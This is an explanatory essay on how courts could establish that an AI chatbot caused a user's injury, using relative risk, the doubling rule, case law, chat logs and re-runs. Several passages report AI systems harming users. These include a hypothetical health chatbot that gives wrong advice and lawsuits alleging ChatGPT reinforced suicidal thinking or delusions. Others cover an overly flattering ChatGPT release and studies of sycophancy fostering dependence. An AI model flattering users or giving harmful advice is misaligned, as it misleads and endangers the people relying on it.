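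*Causality and Association* (Mengersen, Moynihan and Tweedie, 2007) divides such a claim into two causal links, from the defendant's action to an exposure and from the exposure to an outcome. In the invented chatbot case, the action is releasing a version that gives wrong advice, the exposure is the advice, and the outcome is a lasting injury. Epidemiologists can help only with the second link, but the claimant has to prove both.

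General causation usually comes first. Epidemiologists measure how often the injury occurs in people with and without the exposure, and divide the first rate by the second to get the *relative risk*. A raised relative risk may be due to chance or to some other difference between the groups, so experts argue about whether the exposure explains it. Many work through considerations that the epidemiologist Austin Bradford Hill published in 1965. *Reference Guide on Toxicology* (Eaton, Goldstein and Henifin, 2025), a chapter of the manual for American judges, lists among them the order of events, the strength of the association, whether risk rises with dose, whether other studies agree, and whether there is a plausible mechanism. Hill treated none of them as compulsory. According to the American Association for Justice, an organisation of claimants' lawyers, several courts have accepted strong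 evidence from animals and from research on mechanisms in place of epidemiology.

To establish specific causation, a doctor often testifies after listing every plausible cause of the claimant's injury and eliminating all but one. Courts call this differential diagnosis or differential etiology. *Reference Guide on Medical Testimony* (Wong, Gostin and Cabrera, 2025) calls differential etiology "a legal invention not used by physicians", who mostly want to know what to treat. The method works well when there are few alternatives and a test for each, but badly when many cases have no known cause, because nobody can test for an unknown cause. Eaton and colleagues cite federal appeal decisions that still accepted an expert's reasons for ruling out unknown causes, even for a disease in which 70% of cases have no identified cause.

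When the claimant has little evidence of this kind, the argument turns on the size of the relative risk.

### The doubling rule

Call the injury rate among exposed people R₁ and the rate among comparable unexposed people R₀. The relative risk, RR, is R₁/R₀. If the exposure did nothing, the exposed group would have had a rate of R₀, so the extra injuries come to R₁ − R₀. As a share of all the injuries in the exposed group, that is

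(R₁ − R₀)/R₁ = 1 − R₀/R₁ = 1 − 1/RR = (RR − 1)/RR.

If we know only that a claimant was exposed and injured, we can use this share as the probability of causation. The chatbot's rates of 3% and 2% give a relative risk of 1.5, and (1.5 − 1)/1.5 is the one in three found earlier. The share exceeds one half only when the relative risk exceeds 2, because the extra injuries then outnumber those that would have happened anyway. So a court that interprets "more likely than not" as a probability above 50%, and has no other evidence, will ask whether the exposure more than doubled the risk.

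The outcome under this rule changes abruptly at a threshold. In the table below, the number of users who would have been injured anyway stays at 2,000, while the number injured because of the chatbot varies.

| Relative risk | Injured users | Injured by the chatbot | Probability for each claimant | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 3,000 | 1,000 | 33% | Everyone loses |
| 1.95 | 3,900 | 1,900 | 49% | Everyone loses |
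| 2.05 | 4,100 | 2,100 | 51% | Everyone wins |
| 2.5 | 5,000 | 3,000 | 60% | Everyone wins |

Suppose 2,000 people would have been injured anyway, and each claimant must show that the maker more likely than not caused their injury. A maker that injures 1,900 more people then pays nothing, while one that injures 2,100 more pays for all 4,100 injuries. This is one reason some scholars prefer to compensate each claimant in proportion to the probability that the maker caused their injury.

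### How courts have used it

The leading American cases concern Bendectin, a drug for morning sickness that about 17.5 million pregnant women took between 1957 and 1982. Two children with limb defects sued its maker, Merrell Dow. The US Supreme Court used their case to change the test for expert evidence and sent it back to the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeal court. Kozinski (1995) wrote for that court in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals, Inc* that California law required the children to show that the drug had more than doubled the risk. Limb defects occur in about one birth in a thousand, so the rate among women who took Bendectin had to be above two in a thousand. None of the children's epidemiologists put it that high. Most of their other experts would say only that Bendectin was "capable of causing" such defects, a claim about general causation.

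The children might well have lost under a less strict rule, since every published study had concluded that Bendectin didn't cause birth defects. But Kozinski also wrote that a relative risk below two "actually tends to disprove legal causation", which seems too strong. If a sound study found a relative risk of 1.5, there would be a one-in-three chance that the drug had caused a given child's birth defects. That isn't enough to win, but it's hardly evidence against the claim, and a claimant could combine it with other evidence. Kozinski accepted in a footnote that the rule would deny compensation to some people whom a drug had injured. He thought it would also be unfair to compensate everyone who might have been affected, and he left the choice between the two to the states.

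The Texas Supreme Court adopted a similar rule in another Bendectin case, *Merrell Dow v. Havner* (1997), and explained it with almost the same numbers as the chatbot example. If six people in 1,000 get a condition without a drug and nine in 1,000 get it with the drug, then six of those nine cases would have happened anyway, and the drug probably didn't cause any particular one. If more than twelve in 1,000 get it with the drug, the drug probably caused any given case. Besides a doubled risk, the court required well-designed studies and a claimant who resembled the people in them.

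In *Merck & Co., Inc. v. Felicia Garza* (2011), Justice Hecht applied the *Havner* requirements to a death that a family blamed on the drug Vioxx, and the family lost. A law firm's summary, GRSM's *Texas Supreme Court Reaffirms Sufficiency Standards for Establishing Causation*, reads the decision as requiring at least two properly designed studies that show a doubled risk before a claimant can prove even *general* causation from epidemiology. That threshold is odd because general causation requires only that the exposure can injure people, and it does injure people if a relative risk of 1.5 reflects a real effect.

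American courts disagree about this. *Gatekeeping Scientific Evidence* (2026), a post on a workers' compensation blog, summarises a recent report by a special master, an official a judge appoints to handle part of a case. The special master concluded that a relative risk below 2 doesn't rule out causation but calls for closer scrutiny of the other Bradford Hill considerations.

A relative risk well above 2 can strongly support a claim. The lawyer's blog Schachtman Law quotes an appeal court's decision in a case about whether Actos, a diabetes drug, had caused a claimant's bladder cancer. The studies in that case reported hazard ratios (relative risks that take account of timing) of 2.54 to 6.97, which the formula converts into probabilities of 61% to 86% that the drug caused the cancer. Smoking was another possible cause, but the claimant's expert estimated that it had raised the risk by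 100% at most, compared with 600% or more for the drug. The court found his opinion admissible.

English judges have departed furthest from the doubling rule, though only for mesothelioma, a cancer caused by asbestos. UKSC Blog's *New Judgment* (2011) explains that medical science can't determine which fibre or fibres started the disease. The House of Lords therefore created an exception in *Fairchild* (2002) that requires a claimant to prove only that the defendant materially increased the risk.

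In *Sienkiewicz v Greif (UK) Limited* (2011), the UK Supreme Court considered how small that increase could be. Enid Costello had worked in a factory with low levels of asbestos in the air. Her job raised her exposure by 18% above what she would have breathed in anyway, according to New Law Journal's *Floodgates set to open after Supreme Court ruling* (2011), and the trial judge found that it had raised her risk by 18% too. A relative risk of 1.18 gives a probability of causation of about 15%. Greif, her employer, argued that it should be liable only if it had doubled the risk. All seven justices rejected that argument for mesothelioma and left it to the judge in each case to decide whether an exposure was too small to matter. Because Parliament had made defendants in these cases liable for the whole loss, Greif had to pay full damages on a 15% probability of causation, whereas a Texas claimant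 with a 33% probability and no other evidence would get nothing.

The exception exists because of a gap in medical knowledge about mesothelioma. According to the Law Gazette's *Negligence*, courts may return to the ordinary balance of probabilities if medical science learns enough about the disease. English lawyers still rely on the doubling test for other diseases, and a chatbot user couldn't count on judges to extend a rule they made for asbestos.

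### When the formula gives only a minimum

The epidemiologists Sander Greenland and James Robins have objected since the late 1980s that courts misread the formula's result. It gives the share of injuries that are extra, but the exposure may have helped to cause a much larger share.

The main example is a disease that starts earlier than it otherwise would. Suppose researchers follow two similar groups of 10,000 people for twenty years, and only one group is exposed to a hazard. The exposure creates no new cases, but everyone in that group who was going to fall ill does so five years sooner.

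| Years | Cases without the exposure | Cases with the exposure |
|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | 0 | 0 |
| 6–10 | 0 | 50 |
| 11–15 | 50 | 50 |
| 16–20 | 50 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | 100 |

Over the twenty years, the relative risk is 1, so the formula gives a probability of causation of zero. But each of the 100 people in the right-hand column lost five years of health because of the exposure. A court could treat that as an injury, even if it awarded damages only for the lost years.

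The epidemiology chapter in an earlier edition of the judges' manual gave hastened disease as a reason to distrust the doubling rule. Schachtman Law's *ALI Reporters Are Snookered by Racette Fallacy* (2015) replies that researchers can calculate relative risks for separate periods after first exposure. In this example, that would reveal the problem, since all the cases in years 6 to 10 are in the exposed group, but it wouldn't fully solve it. In years 11 to 15 the relative risk is again about 1, although each exposed person who fell ill then would otherwise have stayed well for another five years.

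The formula also undercounts victims if an exposure protects some people and injures others. At the extreme, the chatbot might have protected all 2,000 people who would otherwise have delayed care and injured 3,000 who would have been fine. The rates would still be 3% and 2%, but the chance that the chatbot had injured any given claimant would be 100%. We can't rule this out from the two rates alone, though it's far-fetched and contradicts the example's assumption that right answers change nothing.

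The formula is exact only under fairly strict conditions. The exposure, rather than another difference between the groups, must account for the relative risk. The exposure must never prevent the injury or hasten one that would have happened anyway. The claimant must face the same risks as the average member of the group. If the exposure sometimes prevents or hastens injuries but the other conditions hold, the formula gives a minimum. If the comparison is biased or the claimant is unusual, the true figure could be higher or lower than the formula gives.

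Chance also adds some uncertainty. If a study of 1,000 chatbot users and 1,000 other people found 30 injuries among the users and 20 among the others, the relative risk would be 1.5, but the 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.9 to 2.6. The chatbot could slightly reduce the risk or more than double it. With 100,000 people in each group and the same rates, the interval would narrow to between 1.42 and 1.59.

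The 5% threshold for statistical significance limits how often researchers would find a "significant" result if the exposure did nothing. It isn't the probability that the exposure injured the claimant, so it can't be compared directly with the law's standard of proof. Barnes (2001) writes in *Too Many Probabilities* that judges and lawyers who are new to statistics want to believe that science simply sets a tougher standard than the law, tolerating a 5% chance of error where the law tolerates 49%. In the larger chatbot study, the result would be overwhelmingly significant, but the chance that the chatbot caused any given claimant's injury would still be only one in three.

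### What the claimant's own history adds

Kozinski describes in a footnote how a claimant could turn a relative risk of 1.5 into one above 2. Suppose smoking and drinking both cause a certain birth defect, and a study finds a relative risk of 1.5 for smokers. Drinking causes some of the defects among the non-smokers' children. A mother who smokes but never drinks could ask for a study that compares smokers with non-smokers among non-drinkers only. That study would include fewer background cases, so her relative risk might be higher than 2.

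The same method could help some of the chatbot's users. Suppose that half of the 100,000 had never put off medical care before, and that 400 of them would have delayed it this time without the chatbot, compared with 1,600 in the other half. If the chatbot injured 500 people in each half, the relative risk would be 900/400, or 2.25, for the first group and 2,100/1,600, or about 1.3, for the second. The probabilities of causation would be 56% and 24%. Under the doubling rule, the 900 people in the first group would now win and the 2,100 in the second would lose, even though the chatbot injured 500 of them.

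This works only if the chatbot adds about the same number of injuries to each half. If it raises everybody's risk by 50%, the relative risk is 1.5 in both halves, and nobody can meet the threshold by showing a clean history. Researchers would have to find out which pattern is closer to the truth.

Causes can also strengthen each other. In an example from Eaton and colleagues, hepatitis B infection raises the risk of liver cancer about tenfold, and aflatoxin, a food contaminant, raises it about threefold. People with both have about sixty times the normal risk. Aflatoxin therefore raises the risk sixfold for someone who already has the virus, and the formula gives a probability of causation of 83%, compared with 67% for someone without the virus. By the same formula, the virus is responsible for 95% of the cancers in people with both exposures, so its share and aflatoxin's add up to far more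 than 100%.

*Causation and Causal Inference in Epidemiology* (Rothman and Greenland, 2005) describes each way of getting a disease as a set of component causes that produces the disease only when it is complete. If a case of liver cancer needed both a virus and a toxin, removing either would have prevented it, so both caused it. The same reasoning may apply when a chatbot's maker argues that a user who became psychotic was already vulnerable. Vulnerability is a rival explanation if the psychosis would have happened anyway, but if it made the chatbot dangerous to that user, the chatbot was a cause too. The 2025 epidemiology chapter, quoted in Schachtman Law's *The 4th Reference Manual's Treatment of Genetic Causes of Disease*, similarly distinguishes genes that act independently of an exposure from those that don't before treating a gene as a competing cause.

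Specific causation is easiest to prove when the disease almost never occurs without the exposure. An early study of workers who handled vinyl chloride, an industrial chemical, found a relative risk of 97 for a rare cancer of the blood vessels in the liver, which gives a 99% probability that the exposure caused an exposed worker's cancer. Schachtman Law's *Signature Diseases in the New Reference Manual* reports that the judges' manual uses the term "signature diseases" for diseases that never occur without the exposure.

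Most of the injuries that people attribute to chatbots are common ones, such as delayed care, depression or suicide. Occasionally a case comes closer to a signature injury, one that rarely occurs without a particular cause. *A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Eichenberger, Thielke and Van Buskirk, 2025) describes a man who arrived at hospital with bromide poisoning after consulting ChatGPT and then replacing his table salt with sodium bromide for three months. Hardly anybody makes that substitution unprompted, so the baseline rate of such poisoning is close to zero.

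### What counts as exposure to a chatbot

Before anyone can calculate a relative risk for a chatbot, they have to decide what contact with which versions counts as exposure. Toxicologists know roughly what exposure to benzene means, and benzene is the same substance in every factory, but a chatbot gives different answers to different people, and its maker may change it every few weeks.

The choice can decide the case. Suppose one million people with urgent symptoms could have used the hypothetical chatbot, and 100,000 of them did. Suppose also that each of the million would have had a 2% chance of delaying care without it.

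| Definition of exposure | People exposed | Injured | Relative risk | Probability of causation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The chatbot was available | 1,000,000 | 21,000 | 1.05 | 5% |
| The person asked it about their symptoms | 100,000 | 3,000 | 1.5 | 33% |
| The person received a wrong answer | 4,000 | 1,080 | 13.5 | 93% |

The chatbot injured the same 1,000 people in every row. Under the doubling rule, they all lose their claims in the first two rows and win them in the third, along with 80 others. A study of "chatbot users" mixes people who read a dangerous answer with many more who read a harmless one, so it may produce a low relative risk even when the dangerous answers are very harmful. Claimants therefore have good reason to look for evidence of what the chatbot told them.

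Dose is harder to define. For a chemical, the National Academies define it as the amount that enters the body, which depends on the size and duration of the exposure. One wrong answer about chest pain may do all its harm in one reading, much as an acute poison does in one exposure. If a chatbot makes someone dependent on it or reinforces a delusion, the better measure is probably hours of use, the length of conversations or how often it agrees with the user. These measures can conflict, because someone who asks a thousand questions about spreadsheets uses the chatbot heavily but may receive none of the relevant dose.

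Unlike most factory workers, chatbot users also choose how much exposure they get. People who are already lonely or unwell may talk to chatbots more, which would produce a rising dose–response curve even if chatbots had no effect on them.

"Unexposed" might mean using no AI, using a search engine or using a different chatbot. More than a billion people now use AI, so those who avoid it are likely to differ from users in age, income and attitude. For a negligence claim, the baseline is the number of injuries that would have occurred without the carelessness. If a careful maker would have released a version with a 1% error rate rather than 4%, that version would have injured 250 people rather than 1,000. Total injuries would have been 2,250 rather than 3,000, so the relative risk of the *carelessness* is 1.33 and the probability of causation is 25%.

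Researchers can make this comparison between versions in an experiment, by randomly assigning volunteers to different chatbots when they think the benefits outweigh the risks, as they do with new medicines. Most epidemiology, by contrast, is observational, because researchers can't ethically give people a substance like benzene to see what happens.

### OpenAI's figures

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania in a given week, and that about 0.15% have conversations with explicit indicators of possible suicidal planning or intent. OpenAI reported 800 million weekly users that month, so these percentages represent about 560,000 and 1.2 million people.

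These numbers are large, but they measure *prevalence*, how common a condition is in a group at a given time, and they have no R₀. Many of the people in distress would have been just as distressed without ChatGPT, and some may have turned to it because they were distressed. The figures would look the same whether ChatGPT made half of these people worse, made half better or did nothing to any of them.

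Outside statistics don't provide a usable baseline. In the US government's 2023 survey of drug use and health, about 1.4% of adults said they had made a suicide plan in the past year. That is much higher than 0.15%, but subtracting one from the other would not make sense. The survey covers a year in one country and relies on answers to a direct question, while the 0.15% figure covers a week worldwide and comes from a company's analysis of its users' chats.

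OpenAI also published failure rates. On a set of difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, it judged that its updated GPT-5 model behaved as intended 91% of the time, up from 77% for the previous version. The failure rate in ordinary use is probably lower than the remaining 9%, because OpenAI chose those conversations for their difficulty. Multiplying 9% by 1.2 million users is therefore not a sound way to estimate the number of dangerous replies a week, though it gives a figure of 108,000.

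### Controlled studies of harm

To estimate a relative risk, researchers need a comparison group. Several studies from 2025 and 2026 have one, although most measure outcomes milder than the injuries in lawsuits.

The study closest to the health chatbot case is *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (2025), by Bean and colleagues. They gave 1,298 people in Britain invented medical scenarios and randomly assigned them to use one of three AI models or whatever source they would normally use. On their own, the models identified a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the models did so in fewer than 34.5%, and they were no better than the control group at choosing what kind of care to seek. This is good evidence that test scores can overstate how much a chatbot helps the public, but it doesn't show that the chatbots led people to delay care, because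 the two groups chose care about equally well and nobody in the study was ill.

In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang and colleagues randomly assigned 981 people to use ChatGPT for four weeks, by text or voice and with different kinds of conversation. People who used it more each day were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable at the end. But the researchers didn't randomise the amount of use, so heavy users may have differed from the start. The trial also had no group without a chatbot, so it can't show whether using ChatGPT was better or worse than using no chatbot.

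Kirk and colleagues came closer to controlling the dose in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025). In trials with about 3,500 people, they adjusted a model's internal activity to vary how strongly it encouraged a relationship with the user. People became most attached to versions that did so moderately, so attachment did not simply rise with the dose. A month of regular use brought no discernible benefit to users' psychological or social health. Attachment may be a step towards injury for some users, but a court would want evidence of the injury itself.

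In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), Myra Cheng and colleagues tested flattery, a plausible design fault, in two experiments with 1,604 people. Those who received a flattering model's response to a personal conflict became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship than those who received a less flattering one. Both groups received AI responses, so the experiments isolate the effect of the flattery, as a negligence claim requires. The results support general causation for a change in attitude, but few courts would award damages for that.

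Studies of more serious outcomes have weaker comparisons. In *Generative AI Use and Depressive Symptoms Among US Adults* (2026), Perlis and colleagues surveyed 20,847 people and found that daily users of AI had about 30% higher odds of at least moderate depression. Even if AI use caused the whole difference, treating the odds ratio of 1.3 as a relative risk gives a probability of causation of only 23%. The proper figure would be lower, because odds ratios exaggerate relative risks for common conditions. The survey also covered only a single point in time, so it can't show whether AI use or depression came first.

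Olsen, Reinecke-Tellefsen and Østergaard searched the records of nearly 54,000 patients in one Danish region's psychiatric services and found 38 whose chatbot use appeared to have had harmful consequences, most often worsened delusions. Clinicians don't routinely ask about chatbots, so there may have been many more. But we can't calculate R₁ or R₀ from these cases, because we don't know how many patients used chatbots or how often similar patients got worse without them.

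None of these studies supplies a relative risk that a court could use for a diagnosed injury. One obstacle is the number of people a trial would need. If an injury affects one user in 1,000, a trial would need about 23,500 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubled risk. Few universities can run a trial that large, but AI companies are better placed because they already test new versions by giving them to only some users. OpenAI described such tests in 2025, when it explained how it had released an overly flattering version of ChatGPT. The company had looked mainly at whether users seemed to like the new version, but the same kind of comparison could measure whether it harmed them.

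## Records and re-runs that connect a rate to one person

A chatbot user may have a written record of everything the chatbot told them, whereas a factory worker who sues over asbestos often has to reconstruct his exposure decades later from job histories and a few old air measurements. Chatbots commonly store each conversation with its date, and the maker can often work out which version gave the answer. If that version still exists, an investigator can also rerun the conversation as often as necessary without hurting anyone.

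### What a log adds

For an injured user of the original health chatbot, a log that shows a wrong answer raises the probability of causation from 33% to 93%. The advice caused the injuries of 1,000 of the 3,000 injured users. Those 1,000 are among the 1,080 injured users whose logs show a wrong answer, and the other 80 would have delayed care anyway.

The log matters so much because everyone the advice injured got a wrong answer, while only 4% of those who would have delayed anyway got one. A wrong answer in the log is therefore 25 times as likely if the advice caused her injury as if it didn't. Finding one raises the odds that the advice caused her injury from 1:2 to 25:2, which is again a probability of 93%.

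This calculation keeps all the assumptions of the original example. The weakest is that wrong answers occur at random, since people who play down their symptoms may be more likely both to delay care and to get bad advice. If 400 of the 2,000 people who would have delayed anyway had received wrong answers, instead of 80, the figure would drop to 71%. If 1,000 had, it would drop to 50%.

A log can also help establish what this person would have done without the chatbot's advice, which no failure rate can show. If she wrote that she had her coat on and was about to leave for the hospital, and the chatbot told her to wait until Monday, she probably wasn't one of the 80. If she wrote that she never goes to hospitals, she may well have been. But a log doesn't show whether she followed the advice or what her family told her that evening, so a court would still want to hear from witnesses.

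### Lawsuits built on chat logs

The best-known injury suits against OpenAI start from records of this kind. In August 2025, Matthew and Maria Raine sued the company in California over the suicide of their 16-year-old son, Adam. They had found months of his ChatGPT conversations on his phone and quoted many of them in their complaint, so they did not need a failure rate to show what ChatGPT had told him. They also alleged that OpenAI's monitoring software had flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm.

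OpenAI replied that the parents had quoted selectively, that ChatGPT had urged Adam to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had had suicidal thoughts long before he used it. The log didn't settle the case, but it let the parties argue about what Adam's own messages showed about his state of mind. In a case built on a rate, they would have had to argue about how many teenagers become suicidal without a chatbot. Rates are still relevant to whether OpenAI was careless. For example, the company acknowledged that same month that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations, which is a general finding about the product.

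Other families have fewer records. The estate of Suzanne Adams sued OpenAI in December 2025, alleging that ChatGPT had reinforced the delusions of the son who killed her. The estate had conversations he had posted online, and it alleged that OpenAI had refused to hand over the rest.

### Repeating the conversation

Sometimes a claimant has kept her question but lost the answer. Perhaps she had pasted the question into a message to her sister. An investigator can then re-run it, but a single re-run proves little, because chatbots usually choose their words partly at random and may answer the same question well one minute and badly the next. A careful re-run would go roughly like this:

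1. Recover the full input, including the exact question, the earlier messages, any uploaded files and anything the chatbot had stored about the user.
2. Load the same version of the model, with the same hidden instructions from its maker and the same safety filters. If the chatbot searched the web, supply the pages it found.
3. Use the same settings, especially the "temperature", which controls how much the wording varies from one answer to the next.
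4. Decide what counts as a wrong answer before looking at any.
5. Generate many new answers from the same point in the conversation and count the failures.

More re-runs give a more precise estimate of the failure rate. If 3 of 10 answers are wrong, the true rate could plausibly be between 7% and 65%, but if 300 of 1,000 are wrong, the range is 27% to 33%. When re-running a long conversation, the investigator should reuse the chatbot's earlier replies from the log, because the user's next message may make no sense after a different reply. If those replies are lost, the investigator has to guess at part of the input, which weakens the result.

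The investigator can then change one thing at a time. If deleting the words "it's probably nothing" lowers the failure rate from 30% to 2%, that phrase triggered the fault. If a competitor's chatbot fails on the same conversation only 1% of the time, the claimant has some evidence that a careful company could have done better.

Suppose the AI answers the claimant's own question wrongly 30% of the time. Because she was injured, she is not a random user, though the maker's lawyer might argue from the 30% rate that she probably received a right answer and should lose. Suppose also that 1,000 people send the same question and, as before, a quarter of wrong answers cause an injury and 2% of people would delay care anyway.

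| | Injured because of the advice | Injured, but would have been anyway | Total injured |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 wrong answers | 75 | 6 | 81 |
| 700 right answers | 0 | 14 | 14 |
| All 1,000 | 75 | 20 | 95 |

Of the 95 injured people, 81 received a wrong answer, so there is an 85% chance that she did. The chance that the advice caused her injury is 75 in 95, or 79%. Any failure rate above 8% would put that chance above one half. But the re-run provides only the 30% failure rate. The one-in-four and 2% figures come from other people, whom she may not resemble.

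The re-run starts from something specific to her, so it isn't quite a bare statistic. It narrows the reference class from everyone with urgent symptoms to people who send this exact conversation. On Thomson's account, it is also better evidence than the overall 4%, because whatever makes the chatbot answer this question wrongly in testing would also explain a wrong answer on the day. But, like the overall rate, it fails the sensitivity test of Enoch, Spectre and Fisher, because the result doesn't depend on which answer she received, so it can't show which one that was.

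Results near 0% or 100% are more decisive. If all 1,000 re-runs fail, a right answer in the original run would need some explanation, so the evidence has the normic support that Martin Smith requires. If none fails, the true failure rate is probably below 0.3%, and the maker has a good defence, provided that the investigator recreated the original conditions. Many conventional prediction programs are easier to check because they always return the same output for the same input, so one faithful re-run can replace the lost record.

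### Experiments with invented inputs

An investigator who has no record of a user's input has to make one up. The High Court in London considered what experiments with made-up inputs can prove in a case that Getty Images, a photo agency, brought against Stability AI, the maker of the image generator Stable Diffusion. Some of the generated images carried versions of Getty's watermark, which contains its trade marks. In *Getty Images (US) Inc & Ors v Stability AI Limited*, Mrs Justice Joanna Smith (2025) first had to decide, for each version of the model, whether at least one real user in Britain had ever generated such an image.

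Getty's team had obtained watermarks from several early versions of Stable Diffusion, often by entering the captions of Getty's own photographs. The experts on both sides agreed that these experiments, which Stability's expert called "a proof of existence", showed only that the model could produce watermarks. Getty accepted that it had no case on how likely the model was to do so. The judge disregarded most of the images because nothing suggested that real users pasted in Getty's captions. In a random sample of 10,000 real prompts to the later versions, only one matched a caption of five words or more, and anyone might have written that prompt, "a flower in the middle of the desert".

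She did accept the prompts containing "news photo" or "vector art", since real people had posted images made with those words. Users had also complained about watermarks, and Stability conceded that they were "non-trivial" in the earliest models. She found that at least one British user of versions 1.2 to 1.4, and of the version 2 models, had probably seen a watermark. For the later models, SD XL and version 1.6, Getty's main experiments had produced no watermarks in 2,600 attempts. Other experiments produced four, but from prompts she considered unrepresentative. Nobody had found an example online, and Getty lost on those versions.

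Getty might have found better evidence in the 243 million user-generated images that Stability had stored. Stability's lawyers said the images would take 472 hours to transfer and be very expensive to store, and Getty decided not to ask for them. The judge said Getty could have taken a sample and couldn't now complain about the result.

The judge was right to discount prompts that nobody was likely to use. But a test that finds no watermarks can also mislead. Stability ran 1,000 randomly chosen user prompts through four versions, generating 4,000 images with each, and found no watermarks. Those versions included 1.4, which the judge found had produced watermarks for real users. A few thousand tries can easily miss a rare failure that still affects many people among millions of users.

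Getty could win without identifying any user because it owned the trade marks, which made it the injured party whoever typed the prompt. According to Mondaq's *Getty granted permission to appeal secondary copyright infringement findings*, the judge refused Stability permission to appeal against her finding of trade mark infringement. An injured chatbot user has to prove more than that somebody received a bad answer, but she has an advantage over Getty if she re-runs her own question, because nobody can object that real people don't write such questions.

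### Lost versions, logs and names

A re-run requires knowing which version of the model was used, but people who post a chatbot's answer or a generated image online often don't mention it. The judge in Getty's case couldn't draw any conclusion from several images because they might have come from a version that wasn't in dispute. Another image dated from more than a month before the public release of the model that Getty said had produced it.

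When a company retires a model, users lose access to it, but the company may keep a copy. Anthropic promised in November 2025 to preserve the models it had released publicly for as long as the company exists. But a preserved model is only part of the system the user dealt with, and the hidden instructions, filters and web pages from that day may be gone. Testing the current version is a poor substitute because the company may have since fixed the fault or introduced a new one.

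Deleting the logs does more damage. While the logs exist, anyone with access can identify the 1,080 injured users who received wrong answers. Once the maker deletes them, those users can't be distinguished from the rest of the group of 3,000, and the probability of causation for each falls from 93% to 33%. Under the ordinary balance of probabilities, they all then lose unless they kept copies or can prove their cases in some other way.

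The maker may have had a good reason for the deletion, since health questions are private. OpenAI has told users that it normally removes a deleted chat from its systems within 30 days. American federal judges can instruct a jury to presume that lost electronic records were unfavourable to the party that lost them, but only if that party meant to deprive its opponent of them. Routine deletion before anyone expects a lawsuit will usually not meet that condition.

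Some logs are de-identified, meaning that the maker has removed names and account details. Researchers can still read every conversation and count all 4,000 wrong answers, so the failure rate is as accurate as it would be with names attached. Courts have ordered AI companies to produce de-identified samples. But nobody can tell from these logs who received the wrong answers. If the maker holds a key that links conversations to accounts, the victims remain unidentified, but a court could order the maker to use the key. If the maker has destroyed the key, the victims are probably unidentifiable. A claimant who remembers an unusual phrase from her conversation might still find it by searching the logs, though so could anyone else who knew the phrase.

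Removing names also makes a story harder to check. Getty relied on messages from members of the public who had seen watermarks, but it blacked out their names and called none of them as witnesses. The judge gave the messages less weight because nobody could ask the senders about anything unclear.

### Averages in place of records

Defendants can misuse a rate as well. From about 2000, the British Post Office ran its branches on an accounting system called Horizon. When Horizon showed a shortfall at a branch, the subpostmaster who ran it had to cover the shortfall. Nearly 600 subpostmasters sued in *Bates v Post Office*, blaming the software for many of the shortfalls, and in 2019 Mr Justice Fraser held a trial about how reliable it was.

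The Post Office's expert, Robert Worden, argued from averages that bugs couldn't explain the losses:

- About 13,560 branches had each produced monthly accounts for 19 years, or roughly 3 million sets of accounts.
- He imagined a bug that had struck 16 times in that period and cost about £1,000 each time.
- The claimants' branches were smaller than average and handled fewer transactions, so he put the chance of that bug striking one of them in a given month at 16 in 8 million, or 2 in a million.
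- To give a claimant even a one-in-ten chance of such a loss in a particular month, Horizon would need 50,000 bugs of this kind, and the experts had found only a handful.

The arithmetic is correct, but it applies to a branch chosen at random, and the claimants were people who had reported unexplained losses. In *This guy should never be let near a witness-box again*, the mathematician Jeremy Dawson compares this reasoning to telling a murder jury that the defendant is almost certainly innocent because only one person in 100,000 is killed each year. The judge made the same point about the claimants, and he also found that bugs didn't occur at random. One seemed to affect only "outreach" branches, and another affected only foreign exchange transactions.

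Under cross-examination, Worden objected that the claimants had come forward years after their losses, so joining the lawsuit couldn't have caused Horizon to go wrong. Dawson answers with two tossed coins. The chance that both are heads is one in four, but it rises to one in two once someone looks at the first coin and reports a head. Looking at the coin doesn't change how it landed. In the same way, a reported loss raises the probability that there was a bug, even though the report didn't cause the bug.

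Worden should have compared bugs with the other causes of an unexplained loss. If theft and human error together caused such losses as often as bugs did, bugs would account for half of them, however rare bugs were. The maker of the health chatbot would make the same mistake if it argued that, because its advice injured only 1% of users, there was a 99% chance that the advice hadn't injured the claimant. Without a log, that chance is 67%.

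Fraser held that Worden's exercise was "of no evidential value". He preferred the work of the claimants' expert, Jason Coyne, who had gone through fault records kept by Fujitsu, Horizon's supplier. Fraser thought a court should look at what happened in the branch that month and at the evidence for and against a particular bug. He added that he would have refused permission to call a statistician on these issues. That seems reasonable where detailed fault records survive. If Fujitsu had destroyed them, a properly constructed comparison of causes might have been the best evidence left.

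### A 90% error rate from appeals

Claimants can also draw a rate from an unrepresentative group. In a suit filed in Minnesota in 2023, patients and their families accuse the American insurer UnitedHealth of using a program called nH Predict to cut off payment for nursing and rehabilitation after a hospital stay. The program estimates how much of this care a patient will need. In their *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024), the plaintiffs allege that UnitedHealth knows the program has a 90% error rate. They base this figure on their belief that patients who appeal win more than 90% of the time.

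The plaintiffs also allege that only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal, a figure they take from a study of a different kind of insurance. If both this figure and the 90% reversal rate were right, 100,000 denials would lead to 200 appeals and 180 reversals. Nobody would have reviewed the other 99,800 denials. The share of wrongful denials could be as low as 0.18% if all the unreviewed denials were justified, or as high as 99.98% if none were. People with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, which would make 90% too high an estimate for all denials, but some of the patients with the strongest cases may be too ill to appeal.

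Even a perfect count of wrongful denials would differ from the program's error rate, because it would leave out cases in which the insurer kept paying and because a person may have made the mistake. The program's developer, naviHealth, is part of UnitedHealth's Optum. An Optum spokesperson, quoted in Becker's *Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*, said that the program is only a guide and that coverage decisions follow Medicare's criteria and the plan's terms. The plaintiffs allege that managers disciplined employees who strayed from the program's predictions. UnitedHealth Group denies these allegations in its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026) and adds that the 90% figure appears to describe the whole market rather than its own plans.

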